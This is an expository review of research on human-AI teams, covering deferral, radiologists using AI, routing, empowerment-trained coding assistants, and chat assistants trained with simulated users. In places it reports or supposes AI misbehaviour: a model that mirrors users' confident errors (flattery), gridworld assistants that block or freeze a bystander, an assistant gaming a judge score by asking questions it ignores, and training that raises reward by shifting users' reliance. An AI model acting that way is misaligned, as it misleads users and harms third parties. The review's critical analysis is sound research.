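Most experiments on human-AI teams don't use deferral. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the journal version of the meta-analysis described earlier, reports that in more than 95 percent of the systems it covers, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

Pairs outperformed the person alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the stronger partner, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. In those three, pairs outperformed the better partner by an average of 0.22, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect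 could be a loss. The meta-analysis therefore provides strong evidence about advice but little evidence about deferral.

The X-ray experiment that Autor and Manyika cite shows in more detail what goes wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose patients from a set of 324 real cases. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. In the two larger versions of the experiment, every radiologist worked under all four conditions. In one of those versions, each radiologist diagnosed the same 60 patients four times, with at least two weeks between repetitions so that they would forget the earlier predictions. Accuracy here means agreement with the combined opinion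 of five specialists in chest radiology, since many of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

In the latest analysis, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. But the radiologists had useful information to add, because clinical history, which the AI was not given, brought their estimates 4 percent closer to the specialists' opinion. A statistical formula that combined their estimates with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86 percent of the radiologists, so there was room for team complementarity.

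The radiologists did not achieve this gain. When they saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18 percent closer to the AI's and they took 4 percent longer. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but hurt when it was uncertain, and on average the two effects canceled out. Lack of preparation probably doesn't explain this. The radiologists had studied fifty examples of the AI's output and passed a comprehension test, and only 16 percent of those surveyed afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate. Paying some of the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

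Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although the predictions were based on the same X-ray they were reading. For example, suppose the odds of a disease are 1 to 6 before the X-ray. A shadow on the image makes the disease three times as likely, which raises the odds to 1 to 2, or a 33 percent chance. If the AI's prediction reflects only the same shadow, it adds no new evidence. A radiologist who counts it as new evidence triples the odds again, to 3 to 2, or a 60 percent chance.

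In their model, counting the same evidence twice can make advice harmful, while giving the AI too little weight only reduces the benefit. They then calculated who should decide each case, including the cost of the radiologist's time. For most cases, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who hadn't seen the AI's prediction. Learning to defer divides cases in a similar way. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help.

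Better feedback might teach people to do this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, and only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went. When participants received explanations of the AI's output but no such feedback, the human–AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30, though this estimate is much less certain. None of the studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. If feedback does help, the meta-analysis underestimates what experienced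 teams can do. But many professionals rarely learn whether their decisions were right.

### Trust, routing and narrowed choices

Training an AI to cover human errors may make its advice less persuasive. Such a model gives up accuracy where people are strong, and these are often the cases where people are confident and notice its mistakes. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, express this in a formula. They assume that people ignore the AI when they are confident. When people are unsure, they follow it with probability

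r = 1 − share of confident cases on which the AI disagrees with them

Suppose people working alone get 40 percent of their unsure cases wrong.

- One AI gets 10 percent of these cases wrong but disagrees with people on half of their confident cases. They follow it half of the time, and their error rate on unsure cases is 25 percent.
- Another AI gets 20 percent wrong but disagrees on only 5 percent of confident cases. They follow it 95 percent of the time, and their error rate is 21 percent.

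A team can perform better with an AI that gives worse advice. Amin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no single model can be the best at both winning people's trust and correcting their errors, so they propose using two. One model agrees with people where they are confident, the other is as accurate as possible where they are unsure, and a simple rule chooses which advice to show. This raised team accuracy by up to 9 percent over an ordinary model and 6 percent over a single model trained for team accuracy. However, they combined data on people's accuracy and confidence with an assumed formula for how people react to advice, so the gains depend on people reacting that way.

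The first of the two models is also uncomfortably close to flattery, because it imitates people's confident judgments even when those judgments are wrong. The formula doesn't penalize this, because it treats confident people as ignoring advice. In practice, confident people sometimes change their minds, and a model that repeats their errors would take away their reason to do so.

Under deferral, a system chooses whether the human or the AI answers, so the person doesn't have to decide when to trust the AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works with recent language models, using 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is being deceptive. Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3 percent right, and committees of three crowdworkers got 62.5 percent. The two often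 failed on different questions, so a perfect router, which always picks the right answer if either source has it, would have scored 78.0 percent.

The actual routers fell far short of this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source. These routers were two-stage systems that left the language models unchanged, and they relied on confidence signals that were only moderately informative. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

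Showing people the AI's suggestions didn't help either. Without them, the committees were right on 37 percent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. With three candidate answers from Sonnet, this dropped to 21 percent. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. They also selected tasks on which a model scored below 70 percent, so the potential gain from adding people is probably smaller in ordinary use.

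Another option is to leave the decision to the person but restrict the choices. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which people had to contain a wildfire by choosing which burning tile to deal with next. An AI scored every possible action and blocked those that scored too far below the best one. A number ε between 0 and 1 set the limit. At ε = 1 the player could choose anything, and at ε = 0 essentially only the AI's top-scoring action remained. An algorithm searched for the ε that gave the highest average game score by trying different values in actual games.

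In this experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 games. Those given restricted choices scored about 30 percent higher than people playing without help, and a little over 2 percent higher than the AI alone. They didn't need to judge when to trust the AI, because the system had already removed the actions it rated worst.

For an employer, however, the relevant figure is the 2 percent, and the employer would have to pay for the player's time, which the score leaves out. The search for ε has the same limitation as learning to defer. It maximizes the score, so if a better AI left people with nothing to add, the best setting would be ε = 0, and the player would only click the one tile still available.

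## Coding assistants trained to increase the user's empowerment

Learning to defer keeps a person involved only while their answers lower the total loss. Empowerment, another training target, measures how much a person's actions influence what happens later, whether or not a machine could do better. In 2025, researchers at UC Berkeley and Princeton used it to train coding assistants that write the predictable parts of a program and then stop, so the programmer makes the next decision.

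### Influence measured in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, introduced the measure for any agent that senses and acts. They based it on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a person's action A and a later state of the world S, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

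Suppose a visitor stands in a hall with four doors to different rooms and tries each door equally often. If every door is unlocked, the visitor's choice fully determines which room comes next, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If two doors are locked, half of the attempts leave the visitor in the hall, and the mutual information drops to 1.5 bits. If all four are locked, it is zero. An assistant with a key can therefore raise the visitor's empowerment without knowing which room the visitor wants. The measure's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on the person's goal, because an assistant that acts on a wrong guess about that goal can do harm.

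Klyubin and colleagues used the highest value that any pattern of choices could achieve, which is about 1.58 bits with two locked doors. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used the person's actual pattern of choices and called the result "effective empowerment". This is easier to estimate from data, but a visitor who always takes the first door has an effective empowerment of zero because the choice is never in doubt, even if the first room is exactly where the visitor wants to be.

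Researchers first tried the idea in simulations and games. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) had people operate a simulated machine by remote control with an assistant trained on an approximation of empowerment. Myers and colleagues trained assistants for a cooperative cooking game. They also proved that effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward a person earns over a long enough period, but the proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states of the world.

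In reality, people care about few of those states, and more influence doesn't always help them. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) construct a case with four goals, three time steps and seven switches that nobody cares about. An assistant chooses between two interfaces. With the first, the person can flip one switch at each step but can't reach any goal. Counting the option of flipping nothing, this allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. With the second, the switches are frozen and the person can reach any of the goals. This allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, because the person either reaches one of four goals at one of three steps or reaches none. An assistant that maximized empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it would choose the first interface.

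Effective empowerment would avoid this mistake if people left the switches alone, because unused switches add nothing to it. But it wouldn't fall if an assistant swapped the effects of two buttons. Each button would determine the outcome as reliably as before, so the mutual information would stay the same, even though a person who kept pressing the old buttons would get the wrong result every time.

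Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead measure how reliably a person could reach each of a wide range of possible goals. Their method still doesn't require knowing the person's actual goal, but someone has to decide which goals to include, and the system needs a model of how people pursue goals.

### A rule for when to stop writing

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied empowerment to code completion, where an assistant suggests the next piece of a program and the programmer accepts or rejects it. These suggestions often start well and then go wrong because the assistant keeps writing past the point where the programmer's intention is clear.

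Their method, Empower, trains a language model to stop earlier. It measures how predictable code is, token by token. A token is the word fragment or symbol that a language model writes in one step. If the model gave a token a probability of one half, the token costs 1 bit. At a probability of one quarter it costs 2 bits, and at 90 percent only 0.15 bits. The method has four steps:

1. Take a program that a person wrote and cut it at a random point.
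2. Use a language model to calculate the cost of each token that the person wrote after the cut.
3. Find the longest stretch whose total cost, its negative log-likelihood, stays below a threshold η.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly that stretch after the cut and then stop.

Suppose the five tokens after the cut have negative log probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 5 bits. With the threshold η set to 4 bits, the assistant learns to write the first four tokens, which total 0.8 bits, and to leave the fifth to the programmer. A 4-bit threshold allows any stretch with a probability above 1 in 16 under the model. A threshold of 0.32 bits raises that minimum to about 80 percent.

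This training needs no user ratings or correct answers. It relies on an upper bound on empowerment. The mutual information between the programmer's next token and the later text can't exceed the uncertainty about that token, which can be roughly estimated from how improbable the token is. Where code is predictable, the programmer has little effective empowerment, like the visitor who always takes the first door, and so loses little by letting the assistant write it.

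But a token can be hard to predict without being important. Whether a programmer calls a variable "total" or "result" is hard to guess, and the choice changes every later line that uses the name, but the program runs the same either way. Empower would leave this choice to the programmer, yet it might write a standard-looking condition that is wrong for this program. The training doesn't measure whether the programmer ends up with more influence. It uses empowerment only to determine how much of each program the assistant learns to imitate.

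The code in the experiments came from Google's language model Gemma-3-27B, not from people. The model wrote one attempted solution to each of 4,138 programming-contest problems. The untrained version of each assistant calculated the probability of each token using only the code written so far, without seeing the problem statement.

### Tests with real and simulated programmers

In the user study, 18 people each worked alone for 25 minutes on one of two short Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks across a grid with lava. They then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. One was trained with Empower, with η set to 4. The other, the baseline, had no Empower training, and its suggestions were capped at 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues chose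 these two because participants in a pilot study had tended to prefer them.

| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

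Empower made 38 percent fewer suggestions than the baseline, and its acceptance rate was 31 percent higher. Fourteen participants preferred Empower and 4 preferred the baseline, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015). Participants also ranked Empower's suggestions as more relevant by 11 to 7, but chance could explain that margin. Judging from the averages, a typical participant accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the baseline, so people apparently preferred the assistant that wrote less of their program.

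However, a preference after 15 minutes is weak evidence about longer use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world conversations with AI assistants, warns that systems optimized for short-term satisfaction may undermine users' empowerment over time. Ellis and colleagues also don't report whether participants solved more of the problem with either assistant than they would have alone, so their study doesn't establish uplift. Because the baseline had no training, their study also can't show whether Empower's stopping rule is better than other ways of teaching a model to write less.

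A second test did include trained baselines. Gemma-3-27B simulated the programmer, so results with real users may differ. It worked on 554 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. In each of up to 50 rounds, the assistant made a suggestion, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and then added up to ten tokens. Empower used a threshold of 0.32 bits. Some baselines were trained on the same code, but with stretches of 10 tokens, 20 tokens or a random length. Others had no such training and were tested with or without a cap on suggestion length.

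The simulated programmer solved 17 to 18 percent of the problems with Empower and 7 to 10 percent with the best baseline, depending on which of three models served as the assistant. Empower also did best when a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, simulated the programmer, but with one assistant it led by only 21.8 to 19.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The original abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* gave an average gain of 192 percent over a trained baseline, but the paper's tables imply a smaller gain. With Gemma as the programmer, the gains over a baseline trained on 20-token stretches were 93, 107 and 151 percent. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the 192 percent figure.

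This test doesn't establish uplift either, because Ellis and colleagues report no score for the simulated programmer working alone. That programmer, Gemma-3-27B, is much larger than the 8- and 14-billion-parameter assistants and might have solved just as many problems without them.

Ellis and colleagues also scored the assistants by how much effort they saved. Under this "discounted pass rate", an incorrect program earns nothing and a correct one earns

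0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

where the programmer does the reading and writing. A programmer who writes a correct 300-token program alone earns 0.86. One who reads and accepts the same program from an assistant earns 0.97. The highest score therefore goes to an assistant that writes the whole program correctly.

### What a better predictor leaves to write

Empower's stopping rule leads in the same direction, although Ellis and colleagues don't discuss this. The amount that the assistant learns to write depends on η and on how well the language model predicts the programmer. If every token costs the same, the longest allowed stretches are:

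| Cost per token | η = 0.32 bits | η = 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 0 tokens | 7 tokens |
| 0.1 bits | 3 tokens | 39 tokens |
| 0.01 bits | 31 tokens | 399 tokens |

If a developer repeats the training with a better predictor, the programmer has less left to write, even with the same objective and threshold. The developer could compensate by lowering the threshold η, which would have to fall from 4 to about 0.75 to keep the stretch at seven tokens when each adds 0.1 bits. But the objective doesn't require this, and the assistant would then stop before text it could have written correctly. This resembles using a negative query cost to make a classifier defer cases it would decide better itself.

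Unlike a deferring classifier, Empower takes over wherever people are predictable, regardless of their skill. An experienced programmer who solves a standard problem in the standard way writes predictable code, so the method treats that code like boilerplate, even though learning to write it may have taken years.

An assistant can't fully predict from the code alone what the programmer wants the program to do. As prediction improves, stating intentions should therefore make up more of the programmer's remaining work. The conference version's lay summary calls the person's part "the interesting work", which seems partly right. A program's value depends on what it does, and deciding that well may require scarce knowledge, such as how hospitals bill insurers. An assistant that takes over the typing would make people with such knowledge more productive, as word processors did for screenwriters.

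But stating intentions earns a wage premium only if few people can do it well. If the assistant does everything else, it would be expertise-leveling, because a billing clerk who has never programmed could describe what the hospital needs.

In a firm, a manager or customer often decides what a program should do, so the intentions may not be the programmer's own. The contest problems in the experiments came with exact specifications, and much of the programmer's text was hard to predict only because Ellis and colleagues withheld them from the predictor. If a developer gave the predictor the manager's or customer's specification, along with the team's earlier code and discussions, much more of the text would become predictable. The remaining influence would then belong mostly to whoever wrote the specification.

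Ellis and colleagues tested only code completion on contest problems, while current coding agents carry out whole tasks on request. The threshold is hard to apply to whole tasks. For a change of 10,000 tokens to stay below 4 bits, the average would have to be below 0.0004 bits per token, which is unrealistic because there are many ways to write the same function. A developer would need to measure uncertainty about decisions that matter, such as whether to delete customer records, and ignore uncertainty about wording. Ellis and colleagues suggest that such an assistant could automatically take any action the person would predictably have taken. Applied to whole tasks, this would automate everything except the actions that are hard to predict.

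Heitzig and Potham's measure is one way to decide on the exceptions. In one of their toy examples, a person gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time, and the system does best by asking for one confirmation before it acts. Skipping the confirmation lets too many mistakes through, while asking for more than one causes delays and accidental refusals that outweigh the extra safety.

### Co-workers as bystanders

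An assistant that gives its user more influence may leave other people with less. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, so that the rest of the team struggles to coordinate its work. A developer's coding assistant might likewise suggest infrastructure changes that break other developers' workflows.

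They studied the problem in simulated worlds of five by five squares. A user and a bystander each walk toward a goal, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. Boxes and walls block the way. In one version, the assistant's training reward was the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps. In another, the assistant inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither reward included the bystander. Yang and colleagues then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities, and the bystander lost empowerment in these shares of them:

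| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no incentive to harm the bystander for its own sake. In one layout, it pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner where the user's goals never appeared, so the assistant never moved the box that was blocking it in.

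Training on empowerment did less damage than goal inference in every row, though the difference in the first two could be due to chance. The gap was largest when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that under goal inference, the bystander's movements were noise that freezing removed. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moves at random, so freezing helped the assistant less.

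The percentages count a loss of any size compared with a random assistant. In the last row, the random assistant also sometimes freezes the bystander. This makes it easy to beat, which may partly explain the low figure of 27 percent.

Yang and colleagues also added the bystander's empowerment to the reward and tested the assistant on 106 layouts, from a separate set, in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of them and did not change significantly in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached more goals and the user reached fewer. The reward weighted the user's and the bystander's empowerment equally, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no weighting is obviously correct. The assistant would also need to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

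A workplace is far more complicated than these grids, but co-workers also share scarce resources, such as meeting rooms, test servers and code reviewers' attention. A reward based only on the user's empowerment gives an assistant no reason to leave any of these for others. Suppose a coding assistant saves one developer an hour a day, but two colleagues each spend 45 minutes a day on repairs as a result. A metric recorded in the first developer's editor would show a gain, even though the team loses half an hour a day.

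Simply adding up everyone's empowerment could still favor the user at a colleague's expense. Heitzig and Potham propose a total that gives more weight to people with little power. In its simplest form, it is

P = −log₂(2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + …)

where I₁ is the first person's power in bits, I₂ is the second person's, and so on. Someone who can reliably reach any of four goals has 2 bits. If two colleagues have 2 bits each, P is 1. If an assistant raises the user to 5 bits and lowers the colleague to 1, the plain sum rises from 4 to 6, but P falls to 0.91. As long as the colleague stays at 1 bit, no gain for the user, however large, can bring P back to 1. Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms and work through its consequences in toy situations, leaving tests with people to later work.

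## Chat assistants trained on whole conversations with simulated users

When a request is vague, a chat assistant can answer at once or first ask what the person wants. Standard training favors answering at once. If raters or a reward model score one reply at a time, a clarifying question scores badly because it doesn't solve anything yet, while an answer that looks finished scores well even if it rests on a wrong guess. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o asked for clarification only 15 percent of the time on a set of ambiguous questions about short stories.

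One remedy is to judge a clarifying question by the answer it leads to. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) collected the answers that different people expected to the same query. Simulated users replied to the model's clarifying question, and each preferred either asking or answering directly, depending on which produced the answer they had expected. Ties went to the direct answer so that the model wouldn't learn to ask needlessly.

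### Crediting a reply with its consequences

CollabLLM, a training method from researchers at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, extends this idea to any kind of reply. For each candidate reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for up to two more turns. The training program does this three times, scores each resulting conversation as a whole, and credits the average to the reply. Wu and colleagues call this the multiturn-aware reward:

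MR(reply) = average of R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)

The score R for a conversation has three parts:

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

The task score compares the final product with a reference, for example by running tests on a program. The middle term penalizes the text that the user has to read and write. For coding and math, λ is 0.0005, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens loses half a point, and one of 2,000 tokens or more loses a full point, as much as a correct solution earns. The last term is another language model's rating, between 0 and 1, of qualities such as how engaging the assistant was.

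With invented numbers, two replies to the same coding request might compare like this:

| Reply | Task score | Tokens | Penalty | Judge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the program at once | 0.33 | 1,400 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Asks a question first | 1.00 | 900 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.35 |

The question contains no program, so by itself it would score zero on the task. It earns the higher reward because the simulated user's answer leads to a correct program with less text.

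In one of the paper's examples, the simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library. The original model immediately writes a function that also converts the text to lowercase and deletes punctuation and common words such as "the", which the user never asked for. The user objects later, but the final program still fails because common words are missing. The trained model first asks which word splitter to use, how to handle errors and whether NLTK is installed, and its program then passes every test. A judge that rated only the helpfulness of the first reply preferred the original model's, but the multiturn-aware reward gave a much higher score to the trained model's questions.

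Wu and colleagues trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of tasks. They compared it with the same model when it was only prompted to ask questions and be proactive, without this training. Scores are out of 100.

| | Documents | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score, prompted only | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Task score, trained | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| Interactivity, prompted only | 62.0 | 33.7 | 46.0 |
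| Interactivity, trained | 92.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5 percent in task performance is the average of relative gains of 5, 18 and 32 percent, which amount to between 2 and 4 points. The average gain in interactivity is 46.3 percent, or about 44 percent if the baseline for math is the model with the prompt rather than without it. A language model rated interactivity and gave top marks to assistants that ask all the relevant questions. Since the training reward already included a similar rating, this gain mainly shows that the model learned what it was rewarded for.

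The trained model also asks for clarification too often. On the ambiguous story questions, it asked 53 percent of the time, up from 16 percent before training. But it answered 72 percent of the clear questions directly, down from 90 percent.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people recruited online write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Participants were 17.6 percent more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the original model and spent 10.4 percent less time. One participant said CollabLLM made them think of things they never had, while another complained of having to repeat information. Participants rated the quality of their own documents, and nobody wrote without an assistant, so the study can't establish whether CollabLLM helped people write better than they would have alone.

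### What the reward counts as good

The reward penalizes the assistant for the words the user writes. If the assistant could guess the whole goal from the first message, it would get the full task score and the smallest penalty by delivering the finished product at once, with the user contributing only one sentence. The task score and the penalty together therefore measure efficiency, or how good the result is relative to the reading and writing it takes.

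The judge's score has the opposite effect, because it can reward a question even when the answer makes no difference. It measures how the assistant behaves rather than the value of what the user adds, so an assistant could raise its score by asking a sensible question and then ignoring the reply. Like a negative query cost for a classifier, the score can keep people in the conversation after they have stopped improving the result.

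During training, the simulated user is useful only because it knows the goal and the assistant doesn't. For the document task, the simulator's prompt includes the finished article that the user is supposed to want. A professional editor and a first-time writer who wanted the same article would therefore be interchangeable. The reward also doesn't test for team complementarity, because it doesn't compare the pair with the user or the assistant alone.

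A fixed penalty on length is a crude measure even of efficiency. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, studied real sessions in which people worked with AI on four tasks. They counted each token the user wrote as 1 and each token the assistant wrote as 0.5, since reading is faster than writing. Among travel plans with the same top rating, this weighted total ranged from 854 to 60,324. Sessions with higher totals tended to produce better summaries of earlier research (a correlation of +0.55) but worse data visualizations (−0.48). A penalty that suits visualizations would therefore discourage useful discussion of a research summary. Wu and colleagues set λ five times lower for documents than for code, but their reason was that documents vary in length.

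Users' reported feelings don't settle which conversations were worth the effort. Imai and colleagues found that, at a given level of quality, people whose sessions took more effort were less satisfied in one dataset but more confident in their work in the other. They also point out that the quickest way to an answer may be wrong for a student who is supposed to learn.

### A simulator specifies the person

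The multiturn-aware reward averages over possible continuations of the conversation, which depend on the simulator. The same reply can therefore earn a different reward with a different simulator, even if the scoring rule stays the same. A clarifying question helps if the simulated user knows the answer and gives it. It only adds tokens if the user has already stated every requirement in the first message, or can't answer and leaves the assistant guessing. By choosing a simulator, a developer makes assumptions about what people know, which mistakes they notice and how much they will put up with.

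Wu and colleagues specified their simulated user in a prompt, which told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play someone who starts with vague requests to save effort and occasionally makes mistakes. The instructions for the human study also asked participants to share their notes gradually rather than paste them in all at once. Both the simulated and the real users therefore held back information, which makes an assistant's questions more valuable. Many people do start with a vague request, but how much an assistant should ask depends on how many people do this.

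In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the simulator matters. They trained several copies of a small assistant with the same judges and learning algorithm, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model that played a user using a prompt adapted from Wu and colleagues. Another was the same model trained further on the users' side of about 269,000 real chatbot conversations.

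In the human test, 283 people worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the one they preferred.

- The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6 percent of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is indistinguishable from chance.
- The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 percent against the untrained assistant and 57.3 percent against the one trained with role-play.

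The role-playing simulator had seemed to work during training. This becomes clear when each assistant meets the other's simulator, with judges scoring the conversations from 0 to 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Assistant trained with role-play | Assistant trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 72.9 | 82.5 |

Suh and colleagues explain that role-playing models are predictable and cooperative, while real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant trained only with role-playing models gets no practice recovering from these behaviors. Using a larger fine-tuned simulator significantly raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one, from 68 to 75 percent on WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests, but using a larger role-playing model didn't help significantly. When WildBench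 responses were scored by how many requirements they satisfied, the choice of simulator made the most difference in creative writing and no significant difference in math or coding, which usually have a correct answer.

These results don't refute the CollabLLM study, although its simulator was also a role-playing model. Suh and colleagues trained a smaller assistant and used judges' ratings as the reward, without a token penalty. Their participants also compared single replies, and such comparisons tend to undervalue clarifying questions. The 58 percent measures how often people preferred a reply, not whether they ended up with a better text.

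Fine-tuning on real messages isn't always enough to make a simulator realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people playing customers of an airline or a shop. The simulators gave too much information at once and rarely objected when the AI agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of similarity to real users, people scored 92.7 out of 100 and the best simulator scored 76.0. UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned on real chats, scored 62.0, below many general-purpose models.

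A likely reason is the change of setting. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator trained on open-ended chats may struggle with the long, detailed instructions customer-service simulations require. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes the same tension between sounding human and sticking to the assigned goal. If developers reward a simulator only for covering its task, it may learn to put every detail into the first message, leaving the assistant nothing to ask about.

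Simply making simulated users less forthcoming doesn't solve the problem either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with simulated users who withheld information the agents needed. These agents served such users no better than agents trained with ideal users did.

The specification can even determine whether a team is complementary. In *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, Li and Nakahara (2026) simulated an analyst who works with an AI system to find the sensors that predict faults in a chip factory. They varied how many of the eight relevant sensors the analyst already knew. When the analyst knew none, the pair beat both the analyst and the AI alone in 93 percent of the settings they tried. When the analyst knew half or more, the pair never did. Changing the weights in the quality score raised the overall share of settings in which the pair beat both from 35 to 67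 percent. Li and Nakahara use the simulation only to check their measurement methods, and they stress that it can't establish whether collaboration helps people.

A simulator can also judge how much users would value an assistant's replies. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators that privately rate each reply from 1 to 5 before responding to it. Before training, the assistant satisfied 28.8 percent of the requirements on WildBench. Training on the simulators' ratings raised this to 41.4 percent. Training with an outside judge instead raised it to 41.1 percent and took more than twice as much computing power.

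But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the ratings the simulator learned from by reading the conversations; the users didn't provide them. In another dataset, Naous and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between their simulators' ratings and those of real people. An assistant trained this way therefore learns to get high ratings from a model's estimate of a person, and the same model also determines how that person behaves.

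For the economic goal of making expertise more valuable, the main limitation is that simulated users lack some of what experts know. An experienced accountant might see that a client has asked for the wrong report. Unless the simulator can notice this too, an assistant gains nothing in training by drawing out the accountant's objection. Fine-tuning on public chats helps only as far as such experts took part and shared what they knew.

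### An objective for the whole interaction

The reward for whole interactions that Chen and colleagues propose is more general. At each step t, the person and the AI both act in a situation x, and the reward may depend on everything that happened before:

maximize the average of Σₜ r*(xₜ, person's actionₜ, AI's actionₜ; history before t)

The AI's actions include asking a question or admitting uncertainty, and the person's include checking or editing a result. A reply that the person likes can still be a bad choice if it causes problems later. CollabLLM is close to a special case of this setup, in which the reward is its three-part score and a simulator replaces the person.

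Chen and colleagues don't specify the reward r*. For a coding assistant, they suggest that it should reflect whether the joint work produces correct, maintainable code while people keep appropriate oversight. They don't say how to measure oversight or how much speed a firm should give up for more of it. People can compare two replies, but comparing two versions of a six-month project is much harder because only one of them happens.

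The test for complementarity raises a similar problem because Chen and colleagues apply it at each step. A developer would have to estimate what the person and the AI would each have achieved alone from there, given their work together so far. A clarifying question might also fail the test at the step when the assistant asks it, if the reward comes only with the finished product.

The person's reliance on the AI also changes over time. Chen and colleagues describe a developer who accepts an assistant's suggestions quickly, becomes cautious after some errors, and checks less again once the assistant has proved reliable. These changes depend partly on what the assistant does, so training can raise the reward by changing how much the person relies on the assistant.

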